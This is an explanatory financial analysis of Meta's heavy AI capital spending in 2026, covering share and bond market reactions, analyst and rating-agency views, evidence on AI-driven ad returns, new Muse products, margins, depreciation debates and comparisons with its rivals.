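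Meta's shares fell about 4.4 percentage points more than the Nasdaq. Such a gap is commonly used to estimate how much of a move is specific to one company, but it is a poor guide here because Meta's news helped cause the wider fall. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as AI spending jitters spark tech sell-off* (2026) reported that Meta's spending plans had raised worries about AI financing. GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines and other power equipment, fell 10.6%, and CoreWeave fell more than 10%.

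### Why did the Nvidia deal have so little effect?

The February deal barely moved Meta's shares, probably because investors already expected Meta to buy a lot of Nvidia's chips. Meta had already published its capital spending forecast, and without a price or delivery schedule for the chips, analysts had little reason to change their own forecasts.

The deal's value to Meta's shareholders is how much better off it leaves Meta than buying the chips another way. If it saved Meta 5% on $80 billion of chips, the saving would be $4 billion, or about 0.25% of Meta's $1.6 trillion market value. Meta's shares often move more than that for no obvious reason. A guaranteed supply could be worth more, but investors couldn't judge how firm the guarantee was.

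AMD's larger fall makes sense for the same reason. Investors already expected Nvidia to keep selling GPUs to Meta, but the plan to use Nvidia's CPUs was a new threat to AMD, one of Meta's main CPU suppliers. A week later Meta agreed to deploy up to 6 GW of AMD's equipment, so AMD's shareholders had less to fear than it first seemed.

Moody's kept Meta's credit rating and stable outlook unchanged on February 27, ten days after the Nvidia deal was announced, according to Insider Monkey's *Meta Platforms Inc. (META)*. The agency cited Meta's strong position in digital advertising.

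Nvidia's shares moved much more on October 22, when they fell 4.4%, partly because of bad news from other chip companies. Its shareholders may care more about whether customers like Meta can keep paying for chips than about any single agreement.

Meta announced the October expansion and the share sale on the same day, so the market's reactions to the two cannot be separated. The shares fell about 3.5% between the last close before the announcement and the close after the sale. Investors usually want a discount to buy a large number of new shares, and that alone could explain the drop.

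### How analysts changed their views

Analysts were calmer than shareholders in October 2025. Debra Aho Williamson, founder of the research firm Sonata Insights, called the spending "absolutely massive" but said 26% revenue growth showed that AI was helping Meta sell ads. Andrew Rocco of Zacks Investment Research said the quarter was "not terrible" and that Meta still expected strong ad revenue.

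More investors had doubts by April 2026. JPMorgan lowered its rating on Meta to neutral and cut its price target, its estimate of the future share price, from $825 to $725. It also predicted that free cash flow would be minus $4 billion for 2026, according to *Meta lifts 2026 CapEx guidance to $125-145B, JPMorgan cuts target to $725*. That forecast is within the range that Meta's October guidance implies.

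JPMorgan's $725 price target was a less useful guide to timing. Meta's shares passed it within five months, peaked at nearly $778, and then fell well below it again.

Melissa Otto of Visible Alpha said in April that investors were "getting a little frustrated" by how much cash Meta was using. They wanted evidence that AI was increasing sales or cutting costs. When asked on the earnings call what signs would show that Meta was on track for a good return, Zuckerberg called it "a very technical question". He said he was watching whether Meta was building leading models and products, and that the company would work on making money from them once they had enough users. His answer gave analysts little to put in their forecasts. S&P Global's *Meta postQ snapshot* (2026) identified user numbers as another concern, describing them as mixed.

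BMO Capital, one of the clearest skeptics, said Meta had the "least visible return on investment story among peers", according to Barchart's *Why Meta (META) shares are trading lower today*. That criticism is narrower than predicting the spending will fail. Most of the benefit to Meta is mixed into its ad revenue, which makes it hard to measure.

After the July results, analysts raised their forecasts for Meta's 2026 revenue by 0.3% and its expenses by 2.5%, so their profit forecasts fell, according to *Meta postQ* (Sharma and Kyal, 2026). TheStreet Pro's *New Meta Rating as Spending Weighs on Expectations* cut its rating of Meta from 1, the best, to 3. It argued that Wall Street hadn't properly worked out how the spending would affect 2026 profits, and that Meta would need outside funding. Meta did raise outside money three months later, by selling shares.

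Minda Smiley, an analyst at Emarketer, was more worried about Meta's reputation. In July she said that claims about social media harming children would make it harder for Meta to build trust in AI, where it was already behind its rivals.

Some analysts stayed positive after the stock fell in October. Stephen Ju of UBS said three years of spending on AI models was starting to produce better advertising results and faster adoption of AI products, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Sinks 694 Points as Meta Stock Slumps After Earnings*. He thought Meta could use versions of its Muse model to improve ad targeting, which might lift revenue above his forecasts for 2027 and 2028.

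On November 2, analysts still thought Meta's shares could rise by more than 40%, according to *Ratingagentur hebt den Warnfinger* (2026). From $620, that would take them to about $870, higher than they have ever been. Price targets tend to change slowly after a sharp fall, so part of that gap may come from forecasts that analysts hadn't updated.

### Why bond investors worry about different things

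Shareholders benefit if Meta's AI spending is hugely successful. Bondholders receive the same interest however successful it is, but they can lose money if it goes badly enough.

Suppose a company worth $1,000 owes $100, so its shares are worth $900. It makes a risky investment that is equally likely to leave the company worth $2,000 or $50. The shares would be worth either $1,900 or nothing, an average of $950, which is $50 more than before. The lenders would get back either $100 or $50, an average of $75, so they lose. Meta's plan is far less risky than this, but the same difference in payoffs explains why lenders may dislike a plan that shareholders accept.

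Bond investors showed some caution in April. They placed $96 billion of orders for Meta's $25 billion bond sale, compared with about $125 billion for its $30 billion sale six months earlier, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026). Demand was still high, but orders fell from about 4.2 times the amount on sale to 3.8 times.

Nearly all the April bonds also carried a higher risk premium, the extra interest a company pays over what the US government pays. Meta's borrowing costs therefore rose both because general interest rates had gone up and because investors wanted more compensation for risk.

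### The cost of insuring Meta's debt

A credit default swap works like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower fails to pay. On October 22 the fee for Meta reached a record 114.79 basis points, or about $115,000 a year to insure $10 million of its debt, KSL reported. 信報's *Meta未來支出承諾激增至8250億美元 股價瀉逾7%* put the fee that day at 119.3 basis points.

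If lenders recovered 40% of their money after a default, an insurance fee of 1.15% would cover a yearly default risk of about 1.9%. The real risk is probably much lower, because the fee includes the insurance sellers' profit and rises when demand is high.

Trading in swaps on ten of the largest cloud companies and chipmakers reached $140 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from about $18 billion a year earlier, according to 杨's *四季度或再迎AI发债潮*. Some buyers probably wanted protection against a general fall in AI companies' bonds and were not particularly worried about Meta.

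The fee had already reached about 114.8 basis points on October 20, the day before Meta's results. Investors were expecting a large new bond sale. In April, Meta had hinted that it wouldn't sell more dollar bonds until at least the fourth quarter, which had now begun. Meta chose to sell stock first, which is better for bondholders because it brings in cash without adding debt.

Investors were also demanding more interest from other companies. The average risk premium on relatively safe corporate bonds worldwide rose to 1.29 percentage points on October 22, the highest since May 2025, according to 杨 in *全球投资级企业债利差创一年半新高，AI融资潮冲击信用市场*. AI borrowing, oil prices and political trouble in France all contributed. In the US, the premium was 0.87 points, below its ten-year average of about 1.09.

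Bond investors disagreed about what would come next. David Del Vecchio of PGIM said investors had little reason to buy while so much new debt might be on the way. John Lloyd of Janus Henderson expected companies to borrow close to $1 trillion for AI in 2027 but thought the market could handle it. Travis King of Voya worried that good results from technology companies might only lead them to spend more. That concern would help explain why Meta's strong revenue did little to reassure its lenders.

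### What the rating agencies did

Rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debts. S&P rates Meta AA- and Moody's rates it Aa3, each the fourth-highest grade on its scale. An outlook indicates which way a rating might move next.

| Agency | Date in 2026 | Rating | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | February 27 | Aa3, unchanged | Stable, unchanged |
| S&P Global Ratings | October 30 | AA-, unchanged | Negative, previously stable |

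S&P's negative outlook means it could lower Meta's rating within about two years, not that it plans to do so now. A one-step cut would still leave Meta with a strong rating. S&P said Meta had fewer ways than its rivals to make money from AI, and that it was unclear how long Meta's capital spending would stay high and its free cash flow would stay negative, according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026).

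S&P expected capex of $140 billion in 2026 and more than $225 billion in 2027. It also thought Meta's debt could rise from about 0.1 times its yearly earnings in 2025 to more than 1.0 times in 2027. That would be a tenfold increase, but from a very low level. (The ratings business operates separately from Visible Alpha.)

S&P changed its outlook four days after Meta announced plans to sell up to $95 billion of stock. Selling stock reduces Meta's need to borrow, but evidently not by enough to settle S&P's doubts about how much Meta will spend and when the spending will pay off.

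In February, Moody's raised a different concern in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026). Moody's said it would count data center leases as debt once they started. Meta's leases that had not yet started came to more than four times its long-term debt. The amount Moody's adds will be smaller, because the leases start over several years and accountants discount future payments. Even so, Meta's debt could grow quickly on this measure without any new bond sales.

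### The November sell-off

Shares tied to AI fell again in November. On November 5, the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. According to Reuters, investors were worried about how companies would finance AI, whether the spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' election victory would slow data center construction. All three concerns matter to Meta, but the company announced nothing new about its capital spending that day.

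The Nasdaq had not recovered by early December. It closed at 24,187 on December 4, 7% lower than on October 22 but about 4% higher than at the start of the year.

Meta's shares had done worse than the Nasdaq even before November. On October 22 they were roughly flat for the year at $653, while the Nasdaq was up 11.9%. A few days later, at $620, they were down about 5% for the year. If they had matched the Nasdaq's percentage change between October 22 and December 4, they would have ended that period at a little over $600. This estimate is rough because Meta's shares can move very differently from the index, as on October 22, when they fell almost three times as much.

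## Can the spending earn a return?

Meta's spending on AI for its ads is probably paying off already, but the roughly $140 billion it plans to spend in 2026 is a much bigger bet. To recover that one year's cost, Meta would need about $35 billion of extra revenue a year if its servers last 5.5 years, or about $60 billion if they last three. Both figures assume it keeps half of each extra dollar after running costs. Better ads could supply part of that revenue, but the rest would have to come from products that earn little so far.

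### Is AI making the ads earn more?

Meta's revenue grew 33%, 28% and 26% from a year earlier in the first three quarters of 2026. Much of the slowdown came from exchange rates, which added about four percentage points to growth in the first quarter and one in the second. Without them, growth was about 29% and then 27%. Meta expected exchange rates to subtract a point in the third quarter, which would put underlying growth at about 27% again.

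That is very fast growth for a company with more than $250 billion in yearly revenue. But revenue also grew 26% in the third quarter of 2025, when Meta was spending little more than half as much on capex. The extra spending hasn't made revenue grow faster yet, and much of it has gone into equipment and buildings that aren't in use.

Meta credits AI with better recommendations, which keep people in the apps longer and make room for more ads, and with better targeting, which makes each ad worth more to the business that buys it. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Li said the time people spent on Instagram had grown by at least 10% in a year, mainly because of better recommendations. The table shows the most specific gains Meta reported on that call and the October 2025 call. A conversion is an action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase.

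| Reported | What Meta changed | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Extended Lattice, a shared design for its ad models, to ads for apps | Nearly 3% more conversions from those ads |
| October 2025 | Tested a larger model for choosing ads | More than 2% more conversions on Instagram |
| July 2026 | Tried LLMs to work out what users like | 1% more conversions in advertisers' apps, from Instagram ads |
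| July 2026 | Combined its GEM ad model with new models of users' behavior | 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook |
| July 2026 | Improved the ranking of Reels | 0.15% more visits to Instagram |

Even small percentage gains in ad revenue are worth a lot at Meta's size. Its ads brought in $63 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $250 billion a year. A 1% increase would add $2.5 billion a year, enough to cover each year's depreciation on almost $14 billion of servers with a 5.5-year life, before counting electricity and other running costs.

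However, a 15.7% increase in conversions raises Meta's revenue only if advertisers respond by buying more ads or bidding more for them. Suppose a shop pays Meta $1,000 for ads that lead to 100 sales. If better targeting raises that to 116 sales and the shop doesn't change its spending, the shop is better off, but Meta still gets $1,000. Many advertisers are probably responding, since the average price of an ad rose 12% in the second quarter and 14% in the third, but Li also attributed part of the second-quarter increase to a stronger economy and exchange rates.

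Meta showed 14% more ads in the second quarter, while its daily users rose only 3%, so the average user saw about 11% more ads. Some of that increase came from people spending more time in the apps, which AI helped with. Some came from Meta fitting more ads into the same time, which doesn't necessarily need expensive chips.

Meta also hasn't said how much computing power each gain took. A 3% gain from changing an existing model, with little added computing power, is weak evidence about the return on a new data center. It's also unclear how far the gains can be added together, because several may come from the same underlying improvement.

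Advertisers were spending at a rate of more than $75 billion a year through Advantage+, Meta's automated ad tools, up from $60 billion nine months earlier. Meta often cites this figure, but it is even harder to interpret. Meta would have earned much of that money anyway, because many of these advertisers had previously set up their campaigns by hand.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that most of these results come from the core business, while spending is growing fastest elsewhere. In October 2025, Li said that Meta's AI lab, its core AI work and its other computing would all add to capex in 2026, with the lab's needs growing the most. Good returns on ad targeting don't show that training larger models will pay off.

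Meta has started using its AI lab's Muse models to analyze posts and ads. In offline tests, they did better than the older systems and cost more than 80% less per item, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Meta didn't say whether it had achieved the same savings in its live apps.

### What could the new products earn?

Meta has many plans for earning money from AI outside its ads, but little revenue from them yet. The closest published measure of that revenue is "other revenue" from its apps, which was $1.0 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That was 73% more than a year earlier but less than 2% of total revenue. Most of the growth came from paid WhatsApp messages and subscriptions.

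**The Muse agent** is the most ambitious product. Zuckerberg said on Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set it up in its first month and a half, and that about a quarter of them use it on a given day. More than a quarter of users shop with it, and their average purchase is over $200.

Most people will use Muse for free. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee on the sales it helps make, and to sell subscriptions to people who want the best models or heavier use. Zuckerberg said that American Muse users already bring in several hundred dollars a year each through Meta's other apps, and that he expects Muse to earn more than that per person over time.

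Shopping fees alone are unlikely to earn a return on the spending. If Meta charged businesses 3%, a user would have to buy $10,000 of goods a year through Muse to bring in $300. If a quarter of users each made one $200 purchase a month, Meta would earn an average of only $18 per user a year. With a billion users, that would still be $18 billion a year, but Muse's first users are North Americans who like new technology, and they probably spend much more than a typical user would.

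The return depends just as much on costs. Zuckerberg expects Muse to become more than ten times cheaper to run within a year. If serving a user costs $200 a year now, a tenfold cut would bring that to $20, still slightly more than the $18 in this example. He said Muse would be profitable once its sources of revenue were "at scale", and that building them would take some time.

**Business agents** answer customers' questions and complete sales on WhatsApp and Messenger. More than a million businesses were using them every week by July 2026. After it started using one, Movida, a Brazilian car rental company, reported 44% more daily bookings through WhatsApp than a year earlier. That increase may include other growth in the business and customers who would otherwise have booked on Movida's website. If a million businesses each paid $100 a month, Meta would earn $1.2 billion a year, less than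 1% of its 2026 capex.

**Access to the models** is a more direct way to sell AI. Other companies can connect their software to Meta's models through an API (application programming interface) and pay for what they use. Meta started with Muse Spark 1.1, which it released on July 9, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*. Barclays analyst Ross Sandler described it as good value but toward the cheaper, less capable end of the market.

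Meta expanded the range in October with its most capable models so far, which it built for personal and professional tasks, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026). In November it added a cheaper model for agents, according to Deutscher's *Meta introduces Muse Ember to power cost-efficient AI agents* (2026). Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so each additional paying customer helps Meta recover that cost.

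Selling to large companies will take different skills from selling ads. In September, Meta launched a division for this, Meta Enterprise Platform, and hired Chirantan "CJ" Desai to lead it (Meta, 2026). Zuckerberg had told investors in July that this would be "somewhat of a new muscle" for the company. Microsoft, Google and Amazon already sell software and computing to many of the same customers.

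**Computing power** could be the quickest thing for Meta to sell. In July, Zuckerberg said Meta was getting many offers for its capacity "at a significant premium over what we paid for it". He thought AI services would bring much higher profit margins than computing power, and that it would be foolish to sell all its capacity for a short-term profit. The offers suggest Meta could recover some of its costs if its own products disappointed, at least while computing power is scarce.

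### Why have profit margins fallen?

Meta's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating expenses, fell from 43% in the second quarter of 2025 to 31% in the second quarter of 2026. It fell from 40% to 20% between the third quarters of the same two years. One-time charges explain roughly half of the first drop and about three-quarters of the second.

| Quarter of 2026 | Margin a year earlier | Margin | Margin without the main one-time charges |
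|---|---|---|---|
| First | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Second | 43% | 31% | 37% |
| Third | 40% | 20% | 35% |

The last column excludes the second-quarter legal and severance charges and the third-quarter teen safety settlement. Without the settlement, third-quarter operating profit would have been $22.9 billion, Gerut reported, up 12% from a year earlier. So Meta's underlying profit is still growing, but only about half as fast as its revenue.

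Research and development costs have lowered Meta's margin more than depreciation has so far. In the second quarter, research and development rose from 27% of revenue to 36%, while depreciation and amortization rose from 9.1% to 10.5%. Research and development includes the pay of Meta's AI researchers and probably much of the cost of developing its models. Meta also attributed part of the increase in its expenses to cloud rental and payments to use other companies' AI models.

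This should worry investors more than a fall caused by depreciation would, because most of the depreciation on the 2026 spending is still to come. Once Meta has bought the servers, it can't cut their depreciation the way it could cut back on research.

In July, Meta still expected its 2026 operating profit to exceed 2025's $83.3 billion. Its October forecasts for revenue and expenses imply only $76-83 billion. The settlement accounts for the change, since without it the forecasts would imply $86-93 billion.

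### How much revenue would pay for the 2026 spending?

A simplified example gives an idea of how much Meta needs to earn. It assumes that:

- Meta spends $140 billion in 2026, the middle of its forecast.
- Servers and network equipment make up 60% of that, or $84 billion, and last 5.5 years.
- Buildings make up the other 40%, or $56 billion, and last 25 years.
- Meta spreads each cost evenly over those years, starting when everything is in use.

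The servers then cost $15.3 billion a year and the buildings $2.2 billion, for a total of $17.5 billion. That is almost as much as the $18.6 billion of depreciation and amortization that Meta recorded on all its assets in 2025. If the servers last only three years, the total rises to $30.2 billion.

Revenue has to cover electricity, staff and other costs as well as depreciation. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta kept about 47% of its revenue after all operating costs except depreciation, amortization and the one-time charges, so 50% is a reasonable round number for its margin. But it kept only about 30% of the revenue it had added since the year before, because its research spending had risen so much. The table shows how much extra revenue Meta would need at each margin.

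| Life of servers | Depreciation per year | Extra revenue needed if Meta keeps 50% | If it keeps 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 years | $17.5 billion | $35 billion | $58 billion |
| 4 years | $23.2 billion | $46 billion | $77 billion |
| 3 years | $30.2 billion | $60 billion | $101 billion |

These amounts would only recover what Meta spent. To also earn 10% a year on the average of $70 billion still invested in the equipment and buildings, Meta would need another $7 billion of pre-tax profit a year, or $14 billion more revenue at a 50% margin.

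Meta's revenue is on course to rise by $54-57 billion in 2026, so an extra $35 billion is achievable. But a lot of that growth would have happened without the new equipment, and Meta has to sustain the extra revenue for years. If capex reached $213 billion in 2027 and were split the same way, it would add $26.6 billion a year in depreciation. Covering the two years' combined depreciation of about $44 billion a year would take $88 billion of extra annual revenue at a 50% margin, or $147 billion at 30%.

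Two more years of growth at the 2026 pace would bring in about $110 billion. That is enough at the higher margin but not at the lower one, so the return depends a lot on whether Meta can stop its other costs from growing as fast as they have in 2026.

### How long do AI chips keep their value?

Meta depreciates buildings over 25-30 years, according to its annual reports. In January 2025, it lengthened the period for many of its servers to 5.5 years. It expected the change to reduce its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion, about 3.5% of that year's operating profit. At about the same time, Amazon shortened the life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing faster.

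Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 financial crisis, argued in November 2025 that large technology companies were depreciating their AI equipment over too many years. He thought it would stay useful for only two or three. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that Meta would overstate its profit by about 21% by 2028.

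Nvidia disagreed. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the same month that A100 GPUs the company had shipped six years earlier were still running at full capacity. Nvidia has an interest in persuading customers that its chips last, but many older GPUs were still in use.

Both sides have a point, because a chip can keep working long after it stops being the best use of the space and power it takes up. If a data center can't get more power and new GPUs do three times as much work per watt, keeping the old ones gives up two-thirds of what the site could produce. Meta might then replace GPUs that still work, but if it has power to spare, it can run both.

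Meta can also move older chips to less demanding work. A GPU that is too slow to train the newest model may still be fast enough to choose ads or run a small chatbot. This gives Meta an advantage over companies that rent out GPUs and have to find a customer for each one.

The offers Meta was getting for its capacity in July are evidence for longer equipment lives. Buyers wouldn't pay more than Meta had paid if they thought the equipment was losing its value quickly. But these were prices during a shortage, and they could fall a lot when the data centers now under construction open and newer chips become easier to get.

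If Meta cut the accounting life of its servers from 5.5 years to three, it would report lower profits at first and higher profits later, but the cash it has already spent would stay the same. The real cost depends on how soon it has to replace the servers. Replacing $84 billion of servers every three years costs an average of $28 billion a year, compared with $15.3 billion if they last 5.5 years.

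### What if Meta builds too much?

Zuckerberg argues that Meta's core business would absorb much of the extra capacity, and that Meta could sell some of it or slow construction. In October 2025, he told investors that Meta kept building what it considered an aggressive amount of capacity and then finding that it needed more. In the very worst case, he said, Meta would have built a couple of years too early and would face "some loss and depreciation" while it grew into the capacity.

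The loss from buying servers too early could be manageable. If a third of the $84 billion of servers sat idle for two years, Meta would record about $10 billion of depreciation on them while earning nothing from them, compared with its 2025 operating profit of $83 billion. If the servers were useful for only three years, the loss would be almost $19 billion, and Meta would have one year left to use them.

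To cover the 2026 spending on its own at a 50% margin, Meta's core advertising business would need $35 billion of extra revenue, which would raise its current ad revenue by about 14%. That is equivalent to 14 improvements of 1% each. Meta regularly reports gains of that size, but it would need these on top of the growth it would get anyway, and they are likely to become harder to find. Businesses also have limited advertising budgets, so at some point better targeting has to take revenue from other companies that sell ads.

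Meta could also slow its spending, but only the part it hasn't already committed to. Its contracts require $121.4 billion in 2027. Even if all of that counted as capex, Meta could still cut about $92 billion from a $213 billion budget.

But Meta is quickly losing its freedom to cut spending as it signs more contracts and leases, and a data center lease costs the same whether the building is full or empty. It has the most room to cut from 2028 onward, because it hasn't decided on its server purchases for that period. Li said in April that Meta could also bring capacity into use more slowly if it needed less.

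Selling spare capacity would work best if Meta were the only company with too much. If demand for AI fell everywhere, Microsoft, Google and Amazon would have spare capacity too, and the offers to buy Meta's at a premium would disappear. A recession would be worse, since it could also reduce Meta's ad revenue. Zuckerberg's reply is therefore fairly convincing if Meta has misjudged its own needs by a year or two, but much less so if the whole industry has overbuilt.

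### Does Meta spend more than its rivals?

Meta spends less on capex than Amazon, Microsoft or Alphabet, but more per dollar of revenue. The table compares the four companies using their annual results.

| Company and year | Capex | Share of revenue | Share of operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 | About $130 billion | 18% | 93% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | $91.4 billion | 23% | 55% |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | $88.2 billion | 31% | 65% |
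| Meta, 2025 | $72.2 billion | 36% | 62% |
| Meta, 2026 (forecast) | $140 billion | 55% | About 103% |

The companies measure capex somewhat differently. Microsoft's figure includes the full value of finance leases when they begin, while Meta counts principal payments as it makes them. Amazon's figure includes warehouses and delivery equipment.

Relative to operating cash flow, Meta's capital spending in 2025 was about the same as Microsoft's and much lower than Amazon's. Meta's spending looks more extreme as a share of revenue because Meta keeps far more of each dollar it takes in than Amazon, which gets much of its revenue from selling goods at a low profit. By 2026, though, Meta's capital spending was on course to exceed its operating cash flow.

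Meta's rivals have also increased their spending. Meta accounted for about 18% of the technology infrastructure spending that Melissa Otto of Visible Alpha counted for 2025, and its share of her 2026 forecast is about the same.

The main difference is still that Meta has no large cloud business. If its own products do well, Meta could keep more of the profit because it doesn't have to share the gains with a cloud customer. The lack of a large cloud business also means outsiders will find out later whether the spending has worked.
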